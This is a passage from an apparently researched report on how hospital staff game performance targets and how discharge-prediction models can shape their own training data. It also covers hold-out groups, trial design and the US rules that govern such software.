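It is less clear whether patients suffered. Eliason and colleagues wrote in an early draft that this timing resulted in worse outcomes, but their abstract published in 2018 omits that claim. Einav and colleagues found no compelling evidence of an effect on deaths. About 30% of these patients die within 90 days of admission, so a large effect would probably have been visible. However, the study could not rule out harm to particular groups or harm short of death, such as an infection. Patients who left on the threshold day were healthier than those who left earlier, which suggests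 that hospitals were keeping people who could already have left.

Later work also suggests that the extra days did patients little good. *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2023) found that most patients would otherwise have gone to nursing facilities, at lower cost, and that going to a long-term care hospital instead left them unaffected or worse off on every outcome the researchers could measure. The study compares places of care, not discharge dates, so it is only indirect evidence about the spike.

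The discharge records behind the spike were accurate. A length-of-stay model trained on them would predict departures on the magic day, and its predictions would hold while the payment rule lasted. In fiscal year 2018, Medicare changed the formula so that payments rise more gradually towards the full amount. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *Long-term care hospital services* (2019) that this greatly reduced the jump. A model trained on the earlier records would still predict a cluster of discharges on that day, even though the date now mattered much less.

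Medicare set the threshold at five-sixths of the previous year's geometric mean stay for the diagnosis, so gaming in one year could move the next year's threshold in either direction. Hospitals raised the mean when they held patients back to reach the threshold, and lowered the mean when they discharged others as soon as they had reached the threshold.

### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a $300 fine for each late patient, about twice the average payment it received for treating one. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe this style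 of government as targets combined with "an element of terror", and argue that it was based on the assumption that gaming did not matter.

Hospitals can meet the four-hour target by moving patients to potentially unsuitable accommodation just before their time is up (Edwards and Black, 2023). Hospitals were reporting good results when the BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* appeared, but it argues that neither the government nor the public could tell real success from gaming.

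Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tried to separate the two. They found a very large spike in departures from emergency departments at four hours. The target applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004, so they had no comparison group. Instead, they estimated how waits would have been distributed without a target and compared that with the actual distribution. By this method, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours, but left before the limit, saved 59 minutes on average.

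Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra patients received little treatment on the wards, so Gruber and colleagues conclude that these admissions were just "placeholders" to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, an estimate that Gruber and colleagues kept in the version published in 2023. The effect was smaller over a full year. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the IFS, the research institute where two of the authors worked, reports that the risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%. Across all affected patients, that would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

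The researchers then asked whether patients benefited from shorter waits or from the extra admissions, and two results point to shorter waits. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions but raised their chances of admission about equally, and the fall in deaths varied with severity. Crowding on the wards changed how many extra patients were admitted but hardly changed the effect on waits, and the fall in deaths did not vary with crowding. Most of the reduction in deaths was also among patients with conditions that benefit from rapid treatment.

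This is good evidence, but it rests on the assumption that doctors did not choose which patients to hurry based on their risk of dying. If they picked patients who were already likely to survive, the target could appear to have saved them when it had not. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference between these patients and others in the characteristics they could observe, but they could not check characteristics missing from the records.

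The same target therefore led to faster treatment, as intended, but also to admissions made mainly to meet it. Those admissions could mislead anyone forecasting beds. Suppose a hospital admits 80 patients a day for an average of five days, and staff start admitting 10 more a day for half a day each to meet the target. Admissions rise by 12.5% and the average stay falls from 5 days to 4.5. The hospital appears to be treating more people more efficiently, but the average number of occupied beds has risen only from 400 to 405.

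### Stopping the clock in New Zealand

New Zealand set a similar target in 2009, requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, looked for signs of gaming in the recorded times at four hospitals.

One sign of gaming was an excess of round numbers in recorded stays. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, only about 10% would be expected to leave at exactly 360. A much higher share suggests that staff were "clock-stopping", recording patients as having left while they were still in the department. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011.

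The researchers also measured the spike in departures just before the six-hour limit among patients admitted to wards. They took the percentage who left in the 15 minutes before the limit and subtracted the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9% left in that period, 4% in the one before and 2% in the one after, the spike would be 6 points. In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had started its own six-hour target a year earlier, had a noticeable spike.

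| | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 points |
| Hospital 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 points |
| Hospital 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 points |
| Hospital 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 points |

A spike alone doesn't prove that anyone falsified a record, because staff may have moved patients at the last minute. Some went to short-stay units, where the hospital could keep observing them after the clock had stopped. At Hospital 4, 24% of all emergency patients in 2012 had recorded stays of 15 minutes or less. Family doctors had referred these patients, and staff sent them straight to a short-stay unit. This can be good care, but Tenbensel and colleagues treat it as gaming because the emergency department hadn't looked after them and shouldn't have counted them.

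Removing these patients from the calculation would make little difference to the hospital's score. If they make up 24% of all patients and all of them met the target, the share within six hours falls from 97.8% to about 97.1%. The practice could have helped more if these patients would otherwise have waited in the emergency department, but it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement since 2009.

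Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that the target first produced real benefits, and that gaming grew later as hospitals opened or expanded short-stay units. Nobody independently checked the recorded times. Where gaming was most common, the researchers attribute it more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives. Their 68 interviews support this explanation, but the interviewer never asked about gaming, so they had only what people volunteered.

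A forecaster can lose track of a patient who moves from the emergency department to a short-stay unit, because she drops out of the department's count but isn't counted as a ward admission. She still occupies a bed and may need another one the next day.

### Discharge before noon

Many hospitals encourage wards to discharge patients before noon, so beds are free when emergency patients need them. A ward can meet this goal by preparing medicines early, or by keeping a patient who is ready to leave in the afternoon until the next morning.

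Suppose a ward discharges ten patients a day, two of them before noon. If staff discharge one more patient each day at 10 a.m. instead of 4 p.m., the share leaving before noon rises from 20% to 30%, and the average stay falls by about 36 minutes. If they instead hold that patient until 10 a.m. the next day, the share also settles at 30%, but the average stay rises by 1.8 hours. A manager who looks only at the percentage would reward both practices equally.

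The evidence against widespread holding comes from the two American programmes, mentioned earlier, that shortened stays while discharging patients earlier in the day. If wards there had kept many patients overnight to improve their figures, average stays would probably have grown. Some patients may still have been held while others left sooner, since the average would not show the difference. A longer average stay would not prove holding either, because sicker patients could also cause it. To detect holding, a hospital would have to record when each patient was medically ready to leave and count how many stayed until the following morning.

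If staff held patients who were ready to leave, the recorded discharge times would be misleading labels for a discharge model. The model would predict that patients who are ready at 4 p.m. tend to leave the next morning, and planners would stop expecting their beds that evening.

### Ambulance diversion as a game

Hospitals can also game their capacity at one another's expense. An overcrowded emergency department can ask the ambulance service to take incoming patients elsewhere, and the service may agree if at least one neighbouring hospital is still accepting them. This should shorten waits overall, because one department is often quiet while another is full. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion* (Deo and Gurvich, 2011) offers an explanation of why the benefit doesn't always appear, using a model in which two departments each try to minimise their own waiting time.

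A small game with invented numbers shows the problem. Each department can either share, by accepting its neighbour's ambulances unless it is truly full, or defend itself, by declaring diversion early. The table gives the average wait in minutes.

| | B shares | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A waits 60, B waits 60 | A waits 90, B waits 50 |
| A defends | A waits 50, B waits 90 | A waits 80, B waits 80 |

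Defending cuts A's wait from 60 minutes to 50 if B shares, and from 90 to 80 if B defends. The same is true for B, so both defend and wait 80 minutes, although they would have waited only 60 if both had shared.

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion* uses queueing theory to model waits at two emergency departments and finds a "defensive equilibrium", in which neither accepts the other's diverted ambulances. Waits are significantly longer than if a central planner coordinated diversion. But the planner would need to know each department's arrival rate and length of stay, and the best overall plan could leave one department worse off. Deo and Gurvich propose a simpler arrangement that the ambulance service could run without exact figures. It comes close to the planner's result, and both departments have a reason to agree to it because they do at least as well as under the defensive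 equilibrium.

This result is theoretical, and some hospitals show more restraint than the model predicts. Hagtvedt, Ferguson and colleagues (2009) describe an Atlanta hospital that waited until it had reached capacity before diverting ambulances.

A forecast could lead hospitals to act defensively earlier. A hospital that expects to be full by evening might declare diversion at noon, and a neighbour with the same forecast might do so at eleven. Anyone reading the diversion log would then think both hospitals were full at midday, when neither was. A regional model that treated diversion as a sign of crowding would be trained on these misleading entries. Wards within a hospital have a similar incentive to hide empty beds, because a ward that reports all of them takes patients that less open wards avoid.

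### Overstating needs to protect patients

Some staff manipulate a system because following it would leave patients without care. *Gaming the system to care for patients*, a study of public home care in Norway, describes nurses who overstated how much time their patients needed, applied for extra services, or disguised one service as another. They wanted time for psychosocial needs and emergencies that the official allocation did not cover.

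A ward nurse could record a later discharge date for a frail patient so that managers don't press for her to leave before anyone has arranged care at home. The patient benefits, and the nurse may also have a more manageable workload, but someone the nurse may never meet waits longer for the bed.

A model can't distinguish an exaggerated need from a real one. If managers discover the exaggeration and cut every estimate by 20%, nurses who reported honestly will get too little time for their patients and have a reason to exaggerate next time. Punishing nurses who exaggerate would not solve the problem that led them to do it. If many of them add 15 minutes to the same kind of visit, the standard allowance for that visit is probably too short.

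### Which parts of a forecast could staff influence?

Staff can game a machine-learning forecast mostly through the records they create in their ordinary work. For example, emergency doctors at the London hospital might start requesting specialists' opinions earlier to secure beds. If this raised the predicted chance of admission by 10 percentage points for each of 20 patients, bed planners would expect to need two more beds. Some of the earlier requests might be medically justified, but the model would treat them all the same way.

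Staff could use discharge orders in a similar way. If a model counts these orders, a doctor who writes provisional ones to get medicines prepared early also raises the forecast of free beds. Hartford's software extracts records at midnight, so staff there would have to enter misleading information the evening before to affect the morning's alerts.

A model with hundreds of inputs, like the one in Oxford, would be harder to manipulate this way, because ward staff don't know how a single entry changes the prediction. But staff who control when a patient leaves can make a prediction come true without understanding the model, by waiting until the predicted day to discharge the patient.

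Virtua's developers suspected that staff had changed their working habits. The change could include gaming, but staff could equally have used the predictions to remove delays.

Staff have little reason to game a forecast that only helps them plan, but they have more once managers use it to compare wards or allocate help, even if no money is involved. New Zealand relied on published results and informal pressure from the health minister rather than fines like England's, and Tenbensel and colleagues still found gaming at all four hospitals they studied.

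## How can a hospital test and retrain a model that shapes its own data?

A hospital usually checks a discharge model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Once staff act on the predictions, a close match no longer shows that patients are doing well. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm a group of patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

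### How AUC can rise while patients do worse

Imagine 200 patients who will all be well enough to leave within five days but need someone to arrange their medicines, transport and care at home. Half live with family and half alone. The hospital has always given everyone this help, and 70% of the patients who live with family leave within five days, compared with 40% of those who live alone. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 70% and 40%.

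Managers then save staff time by helping only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%. Patients who live alone lose the help, and only 25% of them now leave within five days.

| | Everyone gets help | Only patients above 50% get help |
|---|---|---|
| Leave within five days, living with family | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Leave within five days, living alone | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.73 |

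At first, 110 patients leave in time and 90 stay, which gives 9,900 pairs. The model ranks 4,200 pairs correctly and 1,200 wrongly. It gives both patients the same score in the other 4,500, and each of these ties counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is 6,450/9,900, or 0.65. After the change, it ranks 5,250 of 9,975 pairs correctly and 750 wrongly. Fifteen more patients are stuck in hospital waiting for a prescription or a lift home, and the model looks better because the gap between the groups has grown.

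The paper calls a model self-fulfilling, for a given threshold, if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It calls a model harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. In its example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

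The proof makes strong assumptions. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as living alone. The hospital treated either everyone or nobody before deployment, and afterwards it decides whom to treat based on that feature. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so a change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
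|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The top row shows the example above. In the bottom row, a hospital that had helped nobody starts helping the patients most likely to get stuck in hospital. If the help works, those patients' outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A manager who judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a programme that was getting people home.

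High accuracy on past data does not prevent the problem, because the proof applies both to models that ranked patients well and to models that ranked them badly. The problem can also occur with ordinary treatments. In numerical experiments in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when the treatment was beneficial on average.

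A hospital can't read the result for its own model off the table, because the Oxford model used 200 variables and wards have never given every patient the same help with discharge. A forecast that affects admissions also changes the mix of patients, which can change the AUC on its own. The theorem proves that a model with a good AUC can still do harm, but it doesn't show how many deployed discharge models do.

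### What calibration can and can't reveal

A calibration check would detect the change in this example, because the model still predicts 40% for patients who live alone but only 25% of them leave. The preprint proves that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. So if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts.

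van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. It could still be useful for planning. A hospital might use it to decide how many nurses to roster on Thursday, which doesn't require anyone to leave sooner. But if a company claims that its model shortened stays and also that the original predictions remained perfectly calibrated, at least one of the claims needs explaining.

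Poor calibration doesn't show whether patients gained or lost. If extra help had raised the share of patients living alone who leave from 40% to 55%, the model would be wrong by the same 15 points. The proof also doesn't cover models with many variables, whose calibration can look unchanged even when patients' outcomes have shifted. Such a model might give two kinds of patient a 60% chance of leaving. If one kind now leaves sooner and the other later, 60% could still leave overall.

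Hospitals usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. In the example, the new model predicts 25% for patients who live alone, and 25% leave. It is calibrated again and its AUC is 0.73, but those patients still get no help under the threshold. Anyone who checks the new model against recent records will find nothing wrong, because the harm is now part of the baseline. The only evidence of it is in the old data.

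### How retraining goes wrong

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the general problem in 2019. They argued that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They warned that refitting the model may not be the best response and recommended modelling the treatment along with the outcome.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses naive updating, in which developers keep replacing the old model with one trained on the latest data. If staff respond to a high prediction by reducing the risk, a higher prediction from one model leads to a lower prediction from the next.

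Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would return to hospital without extra care, and that staff arrange follow-up visits in proportion to the predicted return rate. For every 10 percentage points predicted, the visits lower the actual rate by 5 points. The first model predicts 40%, so staff arrange many visits and 20% return. The retrained model predicts 20%, so staff arrange half as many visits and 30% return. The next model predicts 30%, and 25% return. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 27%. The final model is accurate, but patients were better off under the first model, when only 20% returned, even though its prediction appeared to be 20 points too high.

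If the visits cut the readmission rate by the full amount predicted, the predictions alternate indefinitely between 40% and zero, like the earlier forecasts of an overfull hospital. Liley and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that predictions converge if treatment responds only weakly to the prediction and risk responds only weakly to treatment. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse measured performance. The underlying mistake is to treat every error as a sign that patients or diseases have changed, when staff actions cause some of them.

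### Simulations of repeated retraining

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, doctors switched to palliative care and the patient died. The next version of the model then learned from a record that appeared to confirm the prediction.

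A model that began with a false positive rate of 20% raised more and more false alarms as the researchers updated it. Its AUC stayed about the same because it still ranked patients in nearly the same order, but more of them crossed the threshold. In another test, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated outperformed one that the researchers retrained every year. Without the feedback loop, the retrained model did better. These tests assumed the worst case, in which doctors followed every prediction. Errors generally grew more slowly when the simulated doctors were sceptical.

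A false prediction of a long stay could have a similar effect on a ward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need more than ten days, and the model wrongly predicts the same for 20% of the other 900, or 180 people. If staff put off arranging care for all 180 and they stay beyond ten days, the records will contain 280 long stays instead of 100. A model retrained on those records would be fitted to a long-stay rate almost three times as high as patients need.

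*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), published by the same team two years later, compares ways of updating a model. Some developers discard old records so that a model adapts to current conditions. The simulations suggest that this is risky when the model influences its own data, because records corrupted by its errors then make up a larger share of the training set. Frequent updates made the damage worse when old records were discarded, but made no significant difference when the researchers kept all of them. Complex neural networks also deteriorated faster than simple ones if they began with many false positives. A silent trial, in which the model runs without showing staff its predictions, can't detect these problems because nobody acts on the predictions.

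The largest of these studies simulated successful treatment rather than harmful mistakes. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used records of 130,000 intensive care patients from Boston and New York. The researchers divided one hospital's data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death and simulated its use in the next. The mildest version assumed that doctors saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. The researchers changed those patients' records from death to survival and retrained the model.

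After one round, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With each model set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

That is a surprisingly large loss from so few changed records, and the rescued patients may not account for all of it. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected some patients the model rated as safe, and that 1% of those patients died as a result. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, this neglect would cause about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the rescues. A model has to flag many more people to catch deaths among patients who look healthy.

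A model that works can also spoil the data used to train another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Preventing 5% of the predicted kidney injuries changed only 18 of 1,074 deaths in the training data, but the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A sepsis alert that shortens some patients' stays could affect a discharge model in the same way.

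In the published version of the study, a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, and two models used together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). All these results come from simulations, so they depend on how often doctors would follow a prediction and how often doing so would change the outcome.

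### Newer evidence on retraining

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) measured those quantities for CHARTwatch in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. The team followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with further action.

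The researchers used what they learned to set up simulations of retraining. The version closest to CHARTwatch assumed that alerts prevented the outcome in 10% of cases. Retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2% each time, much less than in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, but the losses added up. A hospital could probably retrain such a model once without much damage. If it retrained every few months, it would need to keep checking the model against data that the model hadn't influenced.

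Retraining can also work well. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, a 2026 paper, describes a model refitted with data from 2018 and 2019 and tested on patients from 2020. Refitting raised its C-index, which measures ranking much as the AUC does, from 0.69 to 0.81 when missing data were left unfilled, and by less when they were filled in. But a prediction can do little to change whether someone has pancreatic cancer, unlike a predicted discharge date, which can easily affect when a patient goes home.

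Other recent work calls for more care over when and how to retrain. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) say that models need updating as patients and their surroundings change, but warn that updates can introduce new risks. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital refuses an artificial lung to anyone below 10%. The patient dies without one, and retraining lowers the prediction for the next similar patient. The paper recommends that developers state which treatments a prediction assumes.

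### Recording what staff did

A hospital needs to know which patients a model influenced in order to separate the model's effects from other changes. Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking these patients, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. Xie and colleagues want forecasts, actions and results recorded. A log for a discharge model should also show who saw each prediction and what they had planned before seeing it.

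Asking staff afterwards whether a prediction changed their minds isn't reliable, because they have already seen it. In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. Doing this for every patient would interrupt work too much, so they propose a random fraction. For one patient in twenty, a charge nurse might enter the discharge date she expects before the software shows its own.

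Developers could use the log to exclude affected patients from retraining, but this creates another bias. The Toronto team tested removing everyone who had an alert and then did not deteriorate, because the alert might have saved them. Suppose 100 patients have alerts, 40 deteriorate anyway, 10 are saved, and 50 would have been fine without help. Removing the 60 who did well leaves only the 40 who deteriorated. The retrained model may rank patients better, but it will learn that an alert means near-certain deterioration. In simulations, Vaid and colleagues also found that excluding patients, or adding a variable that marks them, recovered only some of the lost performance.

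### Predicting what would happen under a stated policy

An ordinary discharge model predicts when a patient will leave under whatever care the hospital provides. A causal model predicts what would happen under a particular policy, such as "a case manager visits on the first day". It can give the same patient two predictions, one with the visit and one without.

In the earlier example, 25% of patients living alone leave in time without help, and 40% do with help. Suppose the figures for patients living with family are 65% and 70%. If staff have time to help just 100 of the 200 patients, they should choose those who live alone, because help makes a bigger difference for them.

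| | Help patients living with family | Help patients living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave within five days, living with family | 70 | 65 |
| Leave within five days, living alone | 25 | 40 |
| Total who leave within five days | 95 | 105 |
| AUC of the original model | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The better policy gets ten more patients home with the same staff time, and the original model has a lower AUC. Ranking patients by how much they would benefit from the help also avoids a mistake that analysts in Chicago caught, in which patients with long predicted stays would have gone to the back of the queue for a case manager.

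Unlike ordinary predictions, these require records of similar patients who did and did not get help. The records must also include any reason for helping a patient that affects how long they stay. If nurses tend to arrange transport for patients whose relatives phone the ward, and those relatives can also look after them at home, the transport will seem more effective than it is. A strict threshold adds to the problem because nobody below it gets help, so the new records contain no information about what help would achieve for those patients. Developers can fill that gap with older data only if nothing else important has changed. A hospital can get the comparison directly by randomly choosing some patients to receive help or to go without the prediction.

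### How large should a hold-out group be?

A hold-out group consists of patients or wards whose care staff deliberately manage without the model. Liley and colleagues describe such a group as a straightforward way to obtain unbiased data for retraining. If the hospital chooses the group at random, it can also estimate the effect of using the model.

The sample size a hospital needs depends on what it wants to learn. The figures below come from standard calculations that assume patients' outcomes are independent and lengths of stay have a standard deviation of five days. For the comparisons, they also assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

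| Purpose | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 40% discharge rate to within 5 points | About 370 held out |
| Estimate a 40% discharge rate to within 2 points | About 2,300 held out |
| Detect a change of 0.67 days in average stay | About 870 in each group |
| Detect a rise in readmissions from 12% to 14% | About 4,400 in each group |
| Detect a rise in readmissions from 12% to 13% | About 17,000 in each group |
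| Detect a rise in deaths from 3% to 3.3% | About 53,000 in each group |

A hospital that admits 80 patients a day and holds out 5% of them has 1,460 held-out patients a year. That is enough to check overall calibration every three months, but detecting even the larger rise in readmissions would take about three years, so hospitals would need to pool their results to check safety.

A group of 1,460 is also small for training a model with hundreds of variables. The hospital could instead train on all its data, then use the hold-out group to correct the probabilities and compare the new version with the old one. It should keep the old version because the simulations suggest that a model without updates can sometimes be better.

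### Is it fair to withhold the model from some patients?

The main ethical objection is that patients in the hold-out group lose whatever benefit the model provides. If Hartford's estimate of 0.67 days saved per patient were right and applied to everyone, 1,460 held-out patients would spend 978 extra days in hospital each year, occupying almost three beds. Liley and colleagues say the ethics need careful consideration. Adam and colleagues (2020) doubted that clinics would accept randomised decisions, because similar patients might get different predictions and doctors would stop trusting the model.

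Hospitals don't know whether discharge predictions help patients, which weakens this objection. Searches of PubMed found no randomised trial of them, and the patients living alone in the earlier example would have been better off in the hold-out group. A hospital that uses the model for every patient exposes them all to an untested change and loses its best way to find out whether that change does harm.

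The hold-out group should lose only the prediction. Doctors would still discharge these patients when they were ready, and case managers would still help them. The hospital can limit any disadvantage by keeping the group small, choosing new patients each time, letting clinicians override the assignment for safety, and deciding in advance which results would end the comparison. An ethics committee should review the plan, and the hospital should tell patients about it.

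The case for a hold-out group weakens as evidence of benefit grows. It would be hard to justify hiding an alert that trials had shown to prevent deaths just to obtain cleaner training data, but easier to justify withholding a bed forecast that saves some patients a few hours. A hospital can also avoid withholding software for long by comparing wards while it is being introduced. The hospital can rarely train the staff of every ward at once, so some wards have to wait anyway, and it can choose the order at random.

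### Why randomising patients misleads when they share beds

Suppose a hospital runs a trial in which staff see discharge predictions for half the patients but not for the other half. The pharmacy can prepare 20 discharge prescriptions on a typical afternoon. Before the trial, ten would have gone to each half. During the trial, staff request medicines first for patients with a high predicted chance of discharge, so 15 prescriptions go to the half whose predictions they can see and five go to the other half.

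In the trial, predictions would appear to triple the number of patients who went home that day. But the hospital discharges 20 people, the same number as before. If it showed everyone's predictions, the pharmacy would still prepare 20 prescriptions, and the benefit would disappear.

The bias can also go the other way. If the predictions free beds, some patients in the hidden group will move up from the emergency department sooner, so the trial will understate what the model achieved. Statisticians call this interference, because one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome. A hospital wants to compare using the model for everyone with using it for nobody, but a trial that randomises patients compares two groups while the hospital uses the model for half of them. A hold-out group of individual patients has the same problem, though it can still give useful data for checking the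 model if few patients compete for the same help.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some clinicians have access to the model and others don't. Randomising whole wards would keep staff on one ward from dividing their attention between the two groups. It doesn't remove competition between wards for the pharmacy, transport and porters, which is one reason that Hartford's comparison of units is hard to interpret.

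Ward trials also need many more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar stays. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between patients on the same ward. With 20 wards, 200 patients on each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is almost 5, so the trial's 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

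A hospital could also randomise by time, with the whole hospital using the forecast in some weeks and working without it in others, so that all the patients competing for beds are under the same policy. It could pair adjacent weeks and toss a coin to decide which week in each pair gets the forecast, which would spread both conditions evenly across the seasons.

One week's decisions affect the next. If staff bring Monday's discharges forward to Sunday, the week with the forecast looks better and the following week looks worse. Staff may also keep habits they learned from the model after it is switched off. Using periods of two to four weeks and excluding the first few days of each from the analysis would reduce these effects but leave fewer periods to compare. If the weekly average number of patients boarding has a standard deviation of six, even a trial with 26 separate weeks under each policy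 could reliably detect only a difference of about five patients or more.

Randomising entire hospitals deals with the problem of shared wards and staff, and the South Korean trial of cardiac arrest alerts shows that several hospitals can adopt a system in random order. Neighbouring hospitals may still affect one another through ambulance diversion. The comparison ends once every hospital has switched to the new system, so any later retraining would need a new hold-out group.

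A before-and-after study is much easier to run, but as van Amsterdam and colleagues note, other policies may change at the same time, as they did at Bradford.

### Which outcomes should decide?

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that hospitals should judge AI by patients' overall health. For a discharge model, this means choosing outcomes that nobody can improve just by sending people home.

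In-hospital deaths are a poor outcome measure. If 30 of 1,000 patients die, but the hospital sends five of them home shortly before they die, its in-hospital death rate falls from 3% to 2.5% even though just as many people died. Counting all deaths within 30 days of arrival avoids this. Including everyone who came to the emergency department also helps. If a forecast leads doctors to admit fewer borderline patients, the admitted patients will be sicker on average, and comparing only them would make the model look worse than it is.

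Readmissions and length of stay are more informative together. A patient who leaves after four days but returns for six has a shorter initial stay than one who leaves after five and doesn't return, but spends only 20 of the 30 days after admission out of hospital, compared with 25. Counting days alive and out of hospital captures both the early discharge and its consequences, although it treats a day in a nursing home as equal to a day at home unless the hospital records them separately.

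The hospital should also measure how long patients board and how many nights they stay after they are ready to leave. It should report each result separately for patients who live alone, patients from poorer areas and other groups who may lose help, because an average can hide harm to them. In the example at the start of this section, the share of all patients who left within five days fell from 55% to 47.5%, but the entire drop came from one group.

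## Who oversees a forecast that counts as operations and not as medicine?

In the United States, a hospital that tests a bed forecast in these ways does so voluntarily. Medical device law excludes software for running a hospital, and on 28 December 2026 the federal government will stop requiring makers of electronic health records to describe the predictive tools they supply. European and English rules cover some of these tools, but mostly those whose purpose is close to individual patient care.

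Regulators classify software mainly by its maker's intended use, but the risk to patients depends on how staff use it. In the Australian simulation, the forecast did not identify individual patients, but when it predicted crowding, the hospital sent eight people home a day early.

### Three products compared

Suppose a company sells three products. An occupancy forecast gives the bed meeting an expected count of 410 patients at midnight. A discharge list ranks the 30 patients on a ward by their chance of leaving tomorrow. An admission recommendation is advice to an emergency doctor on whether to admit a 78-year-old woman with pneumonia. The table shows the likely regulatory status of each product. These are interpretations of the rules, and a regulator could disagree.

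| | Occupancy forecast | Ranked discharge list | Admission recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Excluded as administrative | Depends on the purpose its maker states | Probably a device if doctors can't check its basis |
| US health-record rule, until 28 December 2026 | Covered if the record's developer supplies it | Covered if the record's developer supplies it | Covered if the record's developer supplies it |
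| EU medical device law | Outside | Depends on the purpose its maker states | Probably a device |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk mainly if it is also a device | High-risk if it triages emergency patients |
| English clinical safety standards | Arguable | Probably apply | Apply |

A small change in what a product shows its users can change whether it counts as operations or medicine. The London software emails planners only the expected number of admissions. If the email also listed each patient's probability of admission, the calculation would be the same, but the product would be much closer to an admission recommendation.

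### What US device law leaves out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software "intended for administrative support of a health care facility". FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, quotes the statute's examples, which include business analytics, admissions and the use of past insurance claims to predict demand.

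An occupancy forecast easily fits this exclusion. The word "admissions" is harder to interpret. In a list with appointment schedules and inventory management, it most naturally means the logistics of admitting patients, not the judgement about whether someone needs a bed. A company could still argue that it covers both.

Another exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

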